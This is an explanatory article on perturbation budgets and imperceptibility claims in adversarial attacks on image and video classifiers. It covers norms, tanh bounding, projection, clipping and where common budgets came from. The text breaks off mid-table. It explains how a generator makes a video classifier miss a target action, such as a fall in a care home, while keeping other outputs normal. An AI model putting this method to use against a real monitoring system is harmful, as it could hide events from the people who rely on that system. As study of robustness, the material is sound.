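# Perturbation budgets and imperceptibility in adversarial attacks on video

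## What a perturbation budget is and why attacks have one

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input that is intended to make the model give a wrong output. Most research concerns classifiers, models that assign a label such as "school bus" or "playing basketball" to an image or video. The perturbation usually looks like faint noise, but an algorithm computes it to cause errors, which it does far more often than random noise of the same strength. The perturbation budget is the largest size the perturbation may have. Most papers write it as ε, but those on universal perturbations, described below, use ξ.

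In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep neural networks. They slightly altered photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale from 0 for the darkest possible pixel value to 1 for the brightest.

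### From images to clips

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. An image of height H and width W therefore contains H × W × 3 colour values. A perturbation is a second grid of the same shape, which the attacker adds to the image value by value.

Video adds a time dimension. A video classifier takes in a clip of T frames, so its input has T × H × W × 3 values. C3D, a classifier that several video attacks have targeted, reads 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels at once, or 602,112 values. An attacker on video can perturb every frame or only some, a choice that attackers on still images do not have. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018), which described its attack as the first on video, tested both options. On 40-frame clips from UCF101, a collection of videos of human actions, perturbing a single frame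 still fooled the network 59.7% of the time, because the network carries information from one frame to the next. But perturbing fewer frames required a stronger change. The paper's score for the average size of the change rose from 0.07 with all 40 frames perturbed to 1.93 with only one.

An attacker can also compute one perturbation and add it to every input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation v, of size at most ξ, that changes the classifier's label with probability at least 1 − δ when added to a randomly drawn image x. The share of inputs whose label changes is the fooling rate. They computed one perturbation for each of six image classifiers and tested it on 50,000 images not used to compute it. The fooling rates ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%.

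Universal perturbations are useful for attacking live video. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, point out that an attacker on a live stream cannot see the coming frames, has no time to compute a new perturbation for each one, and does not know where the classifier's clips begin and end. A pattern prepared in advance solves the first two problems, and Li and colleagues addressed the third by designing theirs to work from any starting frame. In many cases, they could add the same still pattern to every frame. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) applies this simpler method to models that trace an object's outline through a video.

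### Measuring the size of a change

To cap the size of a perturbation, an attacker needs a way to reduce thousands of changes to one number. The usual tools are norms. Write the perturbation as a list of changes r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ), one for each colour value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three norms that attacks most often use:

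- L0 is the number of entries that are not zero.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²).
- L∞, also called the max norm, is the largest single change, ‖r‖∞ = max(|r₁|, |r₂|, …, |rₙ|).

Take four grey pixels whose values change by 3, −4, 0 and 12. Three of them changed, so L0 is 3. L2 is √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = √169 = 13. L∞ is 12. Now suppose that all four pixels change by 12 in one direction or the other:

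| Measure | Changes of 3, −4, 0, 12 | Changes of 12, −12, 12, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 4 |
| L2 | 13 | 24 |
| L∞ | 12 | 12 |
| Mean absolute change | 4.75 | 12 |

L∞ is the same for both perturbations, although the second alters the picture much more. A cap on L∞ limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner compute L0 by counting pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once.

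The last row of the table is the average absolute change. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this average as a common measure for attacks on images and videos. Wei and colleagues minimised a measure more specific to video, the L2,1 norm, which is the sum of the L2 norms of each frame's perturbation. Minimising it favours perturbations that leave most frames unchanged.

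The norms also behave differently as the input grows. If an attacker changes every value in a C3D clip by 8, L∞ is 8, the same as for one frame. L2 is 8 × √602,112, or about 6,208, which is four times the figure for one frame. An L2 budget therefore means little without the dimensions of the clip, while an L∞ budget can be carried over from images to video unchanged. Even a small L∞ change can have a large effect when the input is large. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the products. If the weights have average magnitude m and the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε × m × n, which grows with n while the L∞ norm stays at ε.

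Budgets are given on two scales. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, the pixel scale, but many programs divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 255 converts an L2 or L∞ budget from the 0–1 scale to the pixel scale, so 8/255, or about 0.031, becomes 8. An L0 budget is a count and does not change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give ε on the pixel scale throughout, whereas Carlini and Wagner use 0 to 1. The conversion rule fails for models that rescale their inputs in another way. Goodfellow and colleagues report an ε of 0.007 for the classifier GoogLeNet, and explain that this corresponds to a change of 1 in a stored colour value after GoogLeNet's own conversion. Multiplying by 255 would instead give 1.8.

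### Why attacks have a bound

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a cat "dog". If she may change the photograph as much as she likes, she can replace it with a photograph of a dog. The classifier then correctly labels it "dog", which reveals nothing about its weaknesses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use this as a check on attack software. With no limit on distortion, any working attack should succeed every time, if only by swapping in an example of another class.

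A limit that is too loose has the same defect. On the 0–1 scale, no colour value is more than 0.5 from the middle, so an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Much smaller budgets are often too loose as well, depending on the pictures. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read MNIST's handwritten digits under noise with an L∞ norm of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most of CIFAR-10's small photographs unrecognisable.

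The bound rests on the assumption that a small enough change to a picture does not change its correct label. If that holds, a researcher can keep the original label and count any change from a correct output as an error, without having people relabel thousands of altered pictures. The assumption is about the picture's content, so it can hold even when people can see the change.

A stated budget also makes results comparable. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of attacks that do not use the model's internals, one attack's success rate rose from 27% at a budget of 1/255 to 100% at 32/255, so a success rate means little without the budget. The budget affects some attacks more than others. Kurakin and colleagues tested a classifier that labelled 78% of unaltered images correctly. Under an attack that takes one large step, its accuracy was 31% at ε = 2 and 30% at ε = 16. Under a version that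 takes many small steps, its accuracy fell from 23% to under 1% over the same range.

In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) list settings besides the budget that affect the measured robustness of a video model: clip length, the choice of frames, the spacing between them and the method of combining results from several clips. They built a common test bed because earlier studies had made these choices in incompatible ways. In their main experiments, they set the L∞ budget for attacks with full access to the model at 8/255, which they describe as a standard value.

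### Fixing the budget or seeking the smallest change

There are two ways to put a limit into practice. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the perturbation within it that does the most damage:

maximise loss(f(x + r), y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, x the input, y its true label, and the loss a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the simplest example. It computes whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the loss, then moves the value by ε in the direction that raises it.

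A minimum-size attack turns the problem round. It insists on an error and looks for the cheapest one:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) ≠ y

Szegedy and colleagues chose a particular wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation, measured by the L2 norm, that would make the classifier assign it. They approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's loss on that label. The video attack of Wei and colleagues also weighs size against loss. Neither attack has a budget in the strict sense, because the optimisation determines the perturbation's size and no limit is set beforehand.

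In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe a trade-off between fixed-budget and minimum-size attacks. Fixed-budget attacks have room to make larger changes, so they cause errors that the model makes with high confidence, while minimum-size attacks keep the changes small and cause less confident errors. Researchers report the success rate at ε for a fixed-budget attack and the mean or median size needed for a minimum-size attack. The median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed, so it is one point on the curve of success against budget, and the success rate at 8/255 is generally a different point. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the two figures cannot be compared directly. An advantage of minimum-size attacks, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) explains, is that their results give the model's accuracy at any budget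 a researcher chooses afterwards, whereas a fixed-budget attack normally needs a new run for each budget.

A minimum-size attack makes the smallest change it can find for each input. A fixed-budget attack only has to stay within its limit, and the fast gradient sign method moves practically every value by the full ε. Whether a viewer could see the result of a fixed-budget attack therefore depends heavily on the budget chosen beforehand.

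### Four claims about visibility

Authors commonly justify that number by saying that it keeps the change invisible. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), which attacks large video models, fixes the bound at 8/255 "to ensure imperceptibility". In *FeatureFool* (2025), another attack on video models, the budget "ensures human invisibility". Such phrases run together claims that need different evidence:

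- The change is small in norm. This is arithmetic, and a computer can check it without any viewers.
- Viewers cannot detect the change. People who are looking for it do no better than chance at telling altered clips from unaltered ones, under stated conditions of screen, distance and time.
- Viewers do not notice the change in ordinary viewing. Someone watching for another reason, with no warning and no original to compare, sees nothing amiss.
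- Viewers still recognise the content. The cat is still plainly a cat, whatever the state of the picture.

A change that nobody can detect will also go unnoticed and leave the content recognisable, but a change can go unnoticed or leave the content recognisable and still be detectable. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that detection depends on how much time people have and whether they have a motive to look for differences, so a change may pass in casual viewing and fail under inspection. Their example of an attack that only has to preserve content is a pirated stream of a boxing match. The pirate crops or re-films the picture to get past a copyright filter, and the audience tolerates this because it wants to see the fight. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change to be wholly indistinguishable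 from the original and found no compelling case, although many attackers would gain from being harder to spot.

A small norm supports the other claims only if it is small enough. The inference is fairly safe for very small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner made a classifier err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which people are very unlikely to notice. Larger perturbations need evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, about 64 steps on the pixel scale, and defended it by arguing that people can still read the digits easily, which is a reasonable claim about content. A paper with a small budget may also claim only that content is preserved. *VoteAlign* (2026), on detecting attacks against an image classifier, sets a budget of 3/255 and requires only that the altered image keep its true label.

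"Imperceptible" literally means that viewers cannot detect the change. "Quasi-imperceptible" is weaker and vaguer. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, define quasi-imperceptible perturbations as ones that introduce "slight visual impairment", in contrast to imperceptible ones. A viewer may therefore be able to see a quasi-imperceptible change. The term is closest in meaning to a change that people do not notice in ordinary viewing, but it has no agreed threshold or test.

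Usage is looser than these definitions. Szegedy and colleagues call their perturbations "hardly perceptible" in one place and "imperceptible" in another. Wei and colleagues report a score named "perceptibility", but compute it as the mean absolute change, which measures the perturbation's size without testing any viewers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues printed a dozen images perturbed with an L∞ budget of 10 on the pixel scale, and invited readers to observe that the perturbation is quasi-imperceptible in most of them. A dozen examples don't give a detection rate, and these are still images rather than video.

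## How tanh scaling, projection and clipping enforce the bound

Li and colleagues took a budget of 10 on the pixel scale from work on still images and applied it to live video. In their attack, a neural network generates the perturbation, and the network's last step ensures that the perturbation cannot exceed the budget. The published version of their paper, *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2019), reports the classifier's error rates without any perturbation, which provide a baseline for judging the attack's success rates.

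### The attack on live video

The attacker in this scenario can alter a video stream between the camera and the classifier C3D, for instance by using malware. She knows C3D's internals and training data. She wants C3D to miss one kind of action, such as an elderly person falling in a care home, and to keep labelling everything else correctly.

Li and colleagues train a second network, the generator, to make the perturbation. It takes in 100 random numbers between −1 and 1 and expands them through five layers into 16 frames of perturbation, enough for one C3D clip. Call the random numbers z and the resulting frames G(z). At each training step, the program adds G(z) to real clips, runs the altered clips through C3D and adjusts the generator's weights. C3D itself stays as it is. The loss depends on Q, the score that C3D gives to a clip's correct label:

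- For a clip x of the target action, the loss is −log(1 − Q(x + G(z))), which is small when the correct label scores low.
- For a clip x of any other action, the loss is −log Q(x + G(z)), which is small when the correct label scores high.

After training, the attacker needs only the 16 finished frames, which she adds to the stream again and again.

The pattern has to work from any starting frame. If a clip begins at the ninth frame of the pattern, C3D receives frames 9 to 16 followed by frames 1 to 8, and an ordinary pattern loses much of its effect. Li and colleagues therefore shift the 16 frames cyclically during training. In one test clip, a pattern trained without these shifts fooled C3D at only four of the 16 offsets, while one trained with them worked at all 16.

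The main test used UCF-101 with "apply lipstick" as the target action. With the shifted pattern, C3D misclassified 84% of the target clips, averaged over all offsets, and still labelled 87.5% of the other clips correctly. Without any perturbation, it misclassified 4.5% of the target clips and labelled 91.8% of the others correctly. The pattern trained without shifting made C3D misclassify 84.5% of the target clips when lined up exactly with them, slightly more than the shifted pattern did, but averaged 68.3% over all offsets. On Jester, a hand-gesture dataset, the shifted pattern made C3D misclassify 85.1% of "sliding hand right" clips and 79.0% of "shaking hand" clips.

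Li and colleagues also tried repeating one still perturbation frame, and reported 87.6% for target clips and 83.4% for the others on UCF-101. These figures may be swapped, because the paper's next sentence reverses the corresponding pair for the moving pattern. In either order, the still pattern did about as well as the moving one.

### Two meanings of "stealthy"

The word "stealthy" in the paper's title mostly refers to the classifier's output. In the slides for their talk, Li and colleagues explain it as "misclassify only the target action". A perturbation trained only to cause errors on everything would attract attention, because the system would start to report strange events. In their test of such a perturbation, C3D labelled "baby crawling" as "cutting in kitchen" and classified only 45.2% of non-target clips correctly. Adding the loss term for other actions raised this accuracy to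 88.0%, with almost no change in the error rate on target clips. This kind of stealth is easy to measure without human viewers.

Whether a guard watching the feed would see the pattern is a separate question. Li and colleagues list quasi-imperceptibility as the first of their two measures of success and argue that a human operator would not notice anything overtly wrong. They did not test this with viewers. Their evidence is a row of original frames printed above the same frames with the perturbation added, which the caption calls "mostly imperceptible to the human eye". The published version shows only the still pattern and omits the frames for the moving pattern to save space, though printed frames could not have shown how that pattern looks in motion.

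### Why a tanh output stays within the budget

The generator's last layer computes a raw number a for each of the clip's colour values. These numbers can be of any size. The generator then applies the hyperbolic tangent,

tanh(a) = (eᵃ − e⁻ᵃ) / (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ)

Both exponentials are positive, so their difference is always smaller in size than their sum, and tanh(a) lies strictly between −1 and 1. The generator multiplies it by ξ to get the change r for that colour value:

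r = ξ × tanh(a)

With ξ = 10, a value that Li and colleagues took from earlier attacks on still images, every change lies between −10 and 10.

The bound holds for any noise, generator weights and training data, so even an untrained generator with random weights satisfies it. Shifting the frames circularly only reorders them, so it also preserves the bound. An attack that instead adds a penalty on perturbation size to its loss has no such guarantee, because a large enough increase in errors can outweigh the penalty.

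The design comes from *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017), which attacked still-image classifiers with a generator that also ends in tanh and a multiplication by 10. The generator was designed to produce a different universal perturbation for each draw of noise, and its fooling rates were averaged over 100 perturbations for each classifier. Tanh and the scaling keep every perturbation within the budget, so they don't need to be checked individually.

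### Saturation

Tanh bounding can slow training down. A network learns from gradients: the program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. On its way back to the generator's weights, this signal passes through the tanh, where the program multiplies it by the slope of r:

dr/da = ξ × (1 − tanh²(a))

The slope is steepest at zero and falls off quickly on both sides. For ξ = 10:

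| Raw output a | Change r | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

Raising a by 0.01 adds about 0.08 to the change when a is 0.5, but only about 0.007 when a is 2. This flattening is called saturation. If early training pushes one colour value to +9.6 but −9.6 would later work better, the signal to move back is only 7% as strong as at a = 0, so the value may stay on the wrong side for a long time. Beyond about a = 9, 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(a) to exactly 1, so the slope is zero and that colour value contributes nothing to training.

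The problem is milder in practice because the generator's weights are shared among many colour values, so training can still adjust them through the values that have not saturated. Also, an attack should often be at the edge of the budget, as in the linear model described above. The loss used by Li and colleagues does not favour small changes, so it does not keep their generator's output away from ±10.

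### Projection and rescaling

Another approach is to let the perturbation grow too large and then correct it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbation v in this way. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. Whenever v does not yet change an image's label, it computes the smallest addition Δv that does, and replaces v with P(v + Δv). P is the projection, which returns the nearest perturbation within the budget:

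P(v) = the v′ that minimises ‖v − v′‖₂ subject to ‖v′‖ₚ ≤ ξ

Here p stands for the norm in use, 2 or ∞. The distance to the nearest perturbation is an ordinary L2 distance in both cases, but the calculation differs. For an L∞ budget, the program clips each value separately:

v′ᵢ = max(−ξ, min(ξ, vᵢ))

For an L2 budget, it shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor:

v′ = v × min(1, ξ / ‖v‖₂)

A projection can undo part of the addition that fooled the latest image, and each addition can spoil the perturbation's effect on earlier images. The algorithm makes several passes over the images and stops when the fooling rate is high enough. It does not search for the smallest perturbation that would reach that rate.

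Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator like Mopuri and colleagues did, but bounded it by scaling. They multiply the generator's whole output f by

min(1, ε / ‖f‖ₚ)

and use the same formula for both norms. They describe the result as having a fixed norm, although the formula only shrinks outputs that are too large and leaves smaller ones alone. With the L2 norm, this is exactly the projection. With the L∞ norm it is not, because one oversized value makes all the others shrink too.

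The four changes from the earlier example, 3, −4, 0 and 12, show the differences under a budget of 10:

| Method | Resulting changes | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bound | 3, −4, 0, 12 | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ projection by clipping | 3, −4, 0, 10 | 10 | 11.2 |
| L∞ scaling | 2.5, −3.3, 0, 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| L2 projection by rescaling | 2.3, −3.1, 0, 9.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Tanh bounding of 0.3, −0.4, 0, 1.2 | 2.9, −3.8, 0, 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.6 |

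Clipping moves the perturbation by a distance of 2 and scaling moves it by about 2.2, so only clipping is the L∞ projection. In the last row, the generator's raw output is one-tenth of each change, so that small changes stay almost the same. Tanh bounding reduces every nonzero change, including those already within the budget, and reduces the largest most.

Researchers have tested all three methods with an L∞ budget of 10 on two similar image classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Projection reached fooling rates of 78.3% on VGG-16 and 77.8% on VGG-19 (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues), scaling reached 83.7% and 80.1% (Poursaeed and colleagues), and tanh bounding reached 77.6% and 83.8% (Mopuri and colleagues). Scaling did best on VGG-16 and tanh bounding on VGG-19, but the attacks also differ in their losses and search methods, so these figures don't show that any way of enforcing the budget makes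 an attack stronger.

### Clipping after every step

Attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image usually clip during the computation. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and clips the image after each one. In the experiments, each step changed every colour value by 1 on the pixel scale, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of ε = 8. Eight steps are enough to move a value from its original to the edge of the budget, and the other two allow for changes of direction.

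Projected gradient descent is a close relative, and *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, gives its update as

x′ ← Π(x′ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x′))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection onto the set of images within ε of the original x. The attack starts from x plus random noise between −ε and ε, so an L∞ attack begins inside its budget. It matters that Π measures from the original image. If the program clipped each step relative to the previous one, ten steps of 1 could add up to a change of 10 under a budget of 8.

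Clipping between steps avoids saturation. A colour value at +8 can move back to +7 at the next step if the gradient changes sign, because the step size does not depend on how close the value is to the edge. Carlini and Wagner point out a drawback for optimisers with momentum, which carry part of their earlier movement into each new step. Clipping changes the image after the optimiser has updated it, so the next step starts from a different point than the one the update produced.

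### A tanh that bounds the image

Carlini and Wagner also use tanh, and it is easy to mistake their formula for the one in the video attack. They needed to keep each colour value of the altered image between 0 and 1, so they introduced a new variable w for each value and set

x′ = ½ × (tanh(w) + 1)

The perturbation is whatever difference results, x′ − x. Since tanh(w) lies between −1 and 1, x′ always lies between 0 and 1, and the optimiser can change w freely without producing an invalid image. But the formula places no budget on the perturbation. If a colour value starts at 0.2 and the optimiser raises w to 3, the new value is 0.998. That is a change of about 0.8, or 203 on the pixel scale. Only the quantity that the attack minimises keeps changes small:

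‖x′ − x‖₂² + c × f(x′)

Here f is zero or less exactly when the classifier assigns the attacker's chosen label, and c is a weight. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that still produces the error, which makes their attack a minimum-size attack, unlike the fixed-budget attack of Li and colleagues.

Code that multiplies the tanh by ξ and adds the result to the image enforces a budget of ξ, while code that uses the tanh to produce the image itself enforces only the valid pixel range.

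Carlini and Wagner compared the tanh substitution with two other ways of keeping values in the valid range. One was projected gradient descent. The other put the clipping inside the function to be minimised. Small changes to a value past the limit then have no effect, so the gradient does not bring it back. The tanh substitution avoids these flat spots. They ran each method on 1,000 cases with MNIST digits. With the best choice of f and randomly chosen target labels, all three methods succeeded every time. The average L2 size of the perturbation was 3.47 for the tanh substitution, 3.41 for projected gradient descent and 4.11 for clipping inside the function, so the tanh substitution was no better than projection in this test.

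*Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) still uses the substitution in the same form to attack image classifiers whose unusual final layer makes them harder to fool.

### Staying between 0 and 255

An attack that bounds the perturbation has the opposite problem, because the altered image may be invalid. If a colour value is 250 and the perturbation adds 10, the sum is 260, which an ordinary image file cannot store. The program therefore clips the sum to the range from 0 to 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives one formula that applies the budget and the range together:

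x′ ← min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

For x = 250 and ε = 10, a proposed colour value of 263 becomes 255, an increase of 5, or half the budget. The value could still have fallen by the full 10.

An attacker who already has the image can account for the valid pixel range while computing the perturbation. A universal perturbation is computed before the image is known, so clipping has to happen afterwards, and its effect depends on the image. A mid-grey area receives the whole perturbation, while a pure black area receives only the positive changes and a pure white area only the negative ones. The same 16 frames of perturbation can therefore change the video less when a scene goes from day to night.

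Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to correct for this loss. Take four colour values of 250, 100, 3 and 128, and a perturbation of +10, −10, −10 and +10:

| | Changes | L∞ | L2 | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | 10, −10, −10, 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| After clipping | 5, −10, −3, 10 | 10 | 15.3 | 7 |
| Rescaled, then clipped | 5, −13.5, −3, 13.5 | 13.5 | 20 | 8.8 |

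Clipping has cut the L2 norm from 20 to 15.3. Rauber and Bethge look for a factor η by which to multiply the perturbation beforehand, so that its norm after clipping is exactly ε:

‖clip(x + η × δ) − x‖ₚ = ε

Here δ is the original perturbation. A larger η causes more clipping, so earlier software searched for η by trial and error. Rauber and Bethge found a way to calculate it directly for L2 and every other norm with a finite p. In the example, η is about 1.35, and the L2 norm returns to 20.

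The correction suits an L2 budget, which limits the total change, but it would break an L∞ budget of 10 because the two mid-range values now change by 13.5. Under an L∞ budget, no other pixel may make up for the change that clipping removes at one pixel. Clipping usually leaves the L∞ norm the same, since one mid-range value that changes by 10 is enough to keep it at 10. A paper can therefore correctly report a budget of 10, and even a measured L∞ norm of 10, when the average change is well below that.

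### Rounding to whole numbers

Tanh produces changes such as 4.62, but image files store whole numbers. A colour value of 100 becomes 104.62, which rounds to 105, so the change is 5. Rounding cannot break a budget that is a whole number on the pixel scale. With a budget of 10, for example, the limits for an original value x are x − 10 and x + 10, which are whole numbers, so nothing between them rounds to a value outside. A budget given on the 0–1 scale may not be a whole number on the pixel scale. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 on the pixel scale, and a change of 7.65 rounds to 8, which exceeds the budget.

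Tanh keeps the change below 10, but rounding can make it exactly 10 in a stored frame. This happens when the raw output exceeds about 1.83, because the change is then at least 9.5. Rounding also removes changes smaller than 0.5, which come from raw outputs between −0.05 and 0.05.

Rounding is more likely to weaken an attack when the changes are small. Carlini and Wagner report that rounding rarely affects the success of the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.1, or about 25 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Their own attack makes much smaller changes, and rounding can undo some of them. When it did, they restored the attack by adjusting one colour value at a time, which never failed. At a budget of 10 on the pixel scale, most changes near the limit are many times larger than the rounding error, so rounding matters less than clipping at 0 and 255.

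### What the bound leaves free

In the video attack, these methods guarantee only that no colour value in any frame differs from the original by more than 10. Many very different perturbations satisfy this bound.

With an L∞ budget of 10, the average change can be anything from 0 to 10. On a 224 × 224 image, the L2 norm can reach 3,880, nearly twice the L2 budget of 2,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used in a separate experiment. That L2 budget, however, would let an attacker change 61 colour values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest of the image untouched, which the L∞ budget forbids.

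The budget also leaves the arrangement of the changes open, though the choice of norm affects it. Under the L2 budget of 2,000, the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues put a bird-like shape in the top left of the picture. Under the L∞ budget of 10, it spread the perturbation out and changed each pixel by the maximum allowed. An attack can also find many different perturbations with the same norm and budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for GoogLeNet by going through the same images in different orders. No pair scored above 0.1 for similarity, on a scale where identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.

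In video, the perturbation can also change from frame to frame. Under a budget of ξ = 10, a pixel may receive +10 in one frame and −10 in the next, a swing of 20. Li and colleagues' perturbations all have this budget but vary over time by different amounts. On UCF-101, the pattern trained without circular shifting varied obviously between frames, while the frames of the shifted pattern looked alike. On Jester, where C3D has to follow the movement of a hand, even the shifted pattern changed more over time. An attacker who wants to control such changes has to do so separately from the budget. *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) does this by adding a term to the attack's objective that is meant to affect how visible the flickering pattern is.

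## Where the values 8, 10 and 16 came from

The L∞ budgets 8, 10 and 16 recur in research on adversarial images and video, but all three came from early work on still images. The value 8 became standard through work on training classifiers to resist attacks. The value 10 comes from the 2016 paper on universal perturbations, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with the norm of an average photograph. The value 16 was the top of the range in an early large experiment and in a 2017 competition.

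### Ten and the 4% argument

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested two norms, with budgets of ξ = 10 for L∞ and ξ = 2,000 for L2. They wanted the perturbation's norm to be "significantly smaller than the image norms" so that the perturbation would be quasi-imperceptible. A footnote gives the average norms of their test images as about 250 for L∞ and about 50,000 for L2.

An image has norms for the same reason that a perturbation does: it is a list of colour values. Its L∞ norm is the largest colour value anywhere in the picture. Its L2 norm depends on how bright the picture is overall and on how many pixels it has. Dividing each budget by the matching average gives the same ratio:

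10 / 250 = 4% and 2,000 / 50,000 = 4%

In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) built a network that cleans perturbed images before they reach the classifier, and tested it with the same two budgets. They state that each budget is about 4% of the mean image norm in their experiments, as in the 2016 paper, and that ξ should be very small compared with the image norm for a perturbation to be quasi-imperceptible.

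The 4% compares the perturbation with the norm of the whole image, so individual colour values can change by much more than 4%. In a photograph of a street at night, most colour values might be around 20 while one lamp reaches 255. The lamp makes the image's L∞ norm 255, so a budget of 10 is 3.9% of the norm, but it is half the original value across most of the picture. The ratio can also fall when the perturbation stays the same. If a photographer brightens a dim picture by adding 50 to every colour value, both of its norms rise and the same perturbation becomes a smaller percentage of them, even though the differences between neighbouring pixels have not changed.

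The argument therefore shows that the perturbation is small relative to the image as a whole. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used twelve example pictures to support the separate claim that people cannot see it. Eight came from the test set and four from a mobile phone. The unperturbed originals are in the supplementary material, so readers of the main paper have nothing to compare the pictures with.

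Later descriptions of the same perturbations vary. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey by Akhtar and Mian, repeats the 4% figure and calls the perturbations in several printed examples "hardly perceptible". A 2021 survey by Akhtar, Mian and colleagues describes a 4% distortion as "often slightly perceivable to the human visual system". It gives this as the reason for the term "quasi-imperceptible", whereas the 2016 paper had argued from the norms. Neither survey cites a viewing test for its description, so both are expert impressions. The later one still counts against reading "quasi-imperceptible" as "invisible", since it comes from specialists who had worked with these perturbations for years.

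### Why the two budgets are not equivalent

The two budgets are each 4% of a different quantity, and they allow quite different perturbations. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by 10 gives an L2 norm of about 3,880. An L2 norm of 2,000, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 colour values, changes each by about 5.2, which is the root mean square (the square root of the average squared change).

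Here are four perturbations of such an image, measured in both ways:

| Perturbation | L∞ | Share of 250 | L2 | Share of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 10 | 10 | 4% | 3,880 | 7.8% |
| Every value changes by 5.15 | 5.15 | 2.1% | 1,998 | 4% |
| A quarter of the values change by 10 | 10 | 4% | 1,940 | 3.9% |
| All values in an 11 × 11 patch change by 100 | 100 | 40% | 1,905 | 3.8% |

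The first perturbation is within the L∞ budget but nearly double the L2 budget, while the patch is within the L2 budget but ten times over the L∞ budget. Only the middle two perturbations are within both. A remark such as "a 4% distortion is often slightly perceivable" must therefore specify the norm, because the first and last rows are each 4% or less by one norm but would look very different.

The attack results also differ between the two budgets. In the 2016 experiments, the L2 budget gave the higher fooling rate on four of the six classifiers and the L∞ budget on the other two. The rates were 90.3% under L2 and 78.3% under L∞ for VGG-16, and 85.6% and 93.3% for CaffeNet. Poursaeed and colleagues also did better under L2 on both classifiers they tested with both norms, with 93.9% against 83.7% on VGG-16 and 94.9% against 80.1% on VGG-19. They used a different generator design for each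 norm, which may explain part of the gap. The L2 budget has the lower ceiling on total change, yet it produced the stronger attack in most of these comparisons, presumably because it lets an attacker put large changes where they most affect the classifier's output.

Akhtar, Liu and Mian also found the L∞ limit too loose when they needed many extra perturbations to train their defence. Computing each one with the 2016 algorithm would have taken too long, so they made synthetic ones by adding small random steps in the directions of perturbations they already had. For the L∞ version, the program stopped when the largest change reached ξ. This alone did not ensure that the result resembled a real perturbation, because one colour value can change by 10 while the rest hardly change. The program therefore kept a synthetic perturbation only if its L2 norm was also at least the average L2 norm of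 the real ones.

### From still images to video

The value 10 reached video classifiers in two steps. Mopuri and colleagues took it from earlier papers and used it for their generator of universal perturbations. Li and colleagues then took it from Mopuri and colleagues and from the 2016 paper. Poursaeed and colleagues also adopted the 2016 budgets, but Li and colleagues do not cite their paper.

| Work | Input | Reason given for the value | Support for low visibility |
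|---|---|---|---|
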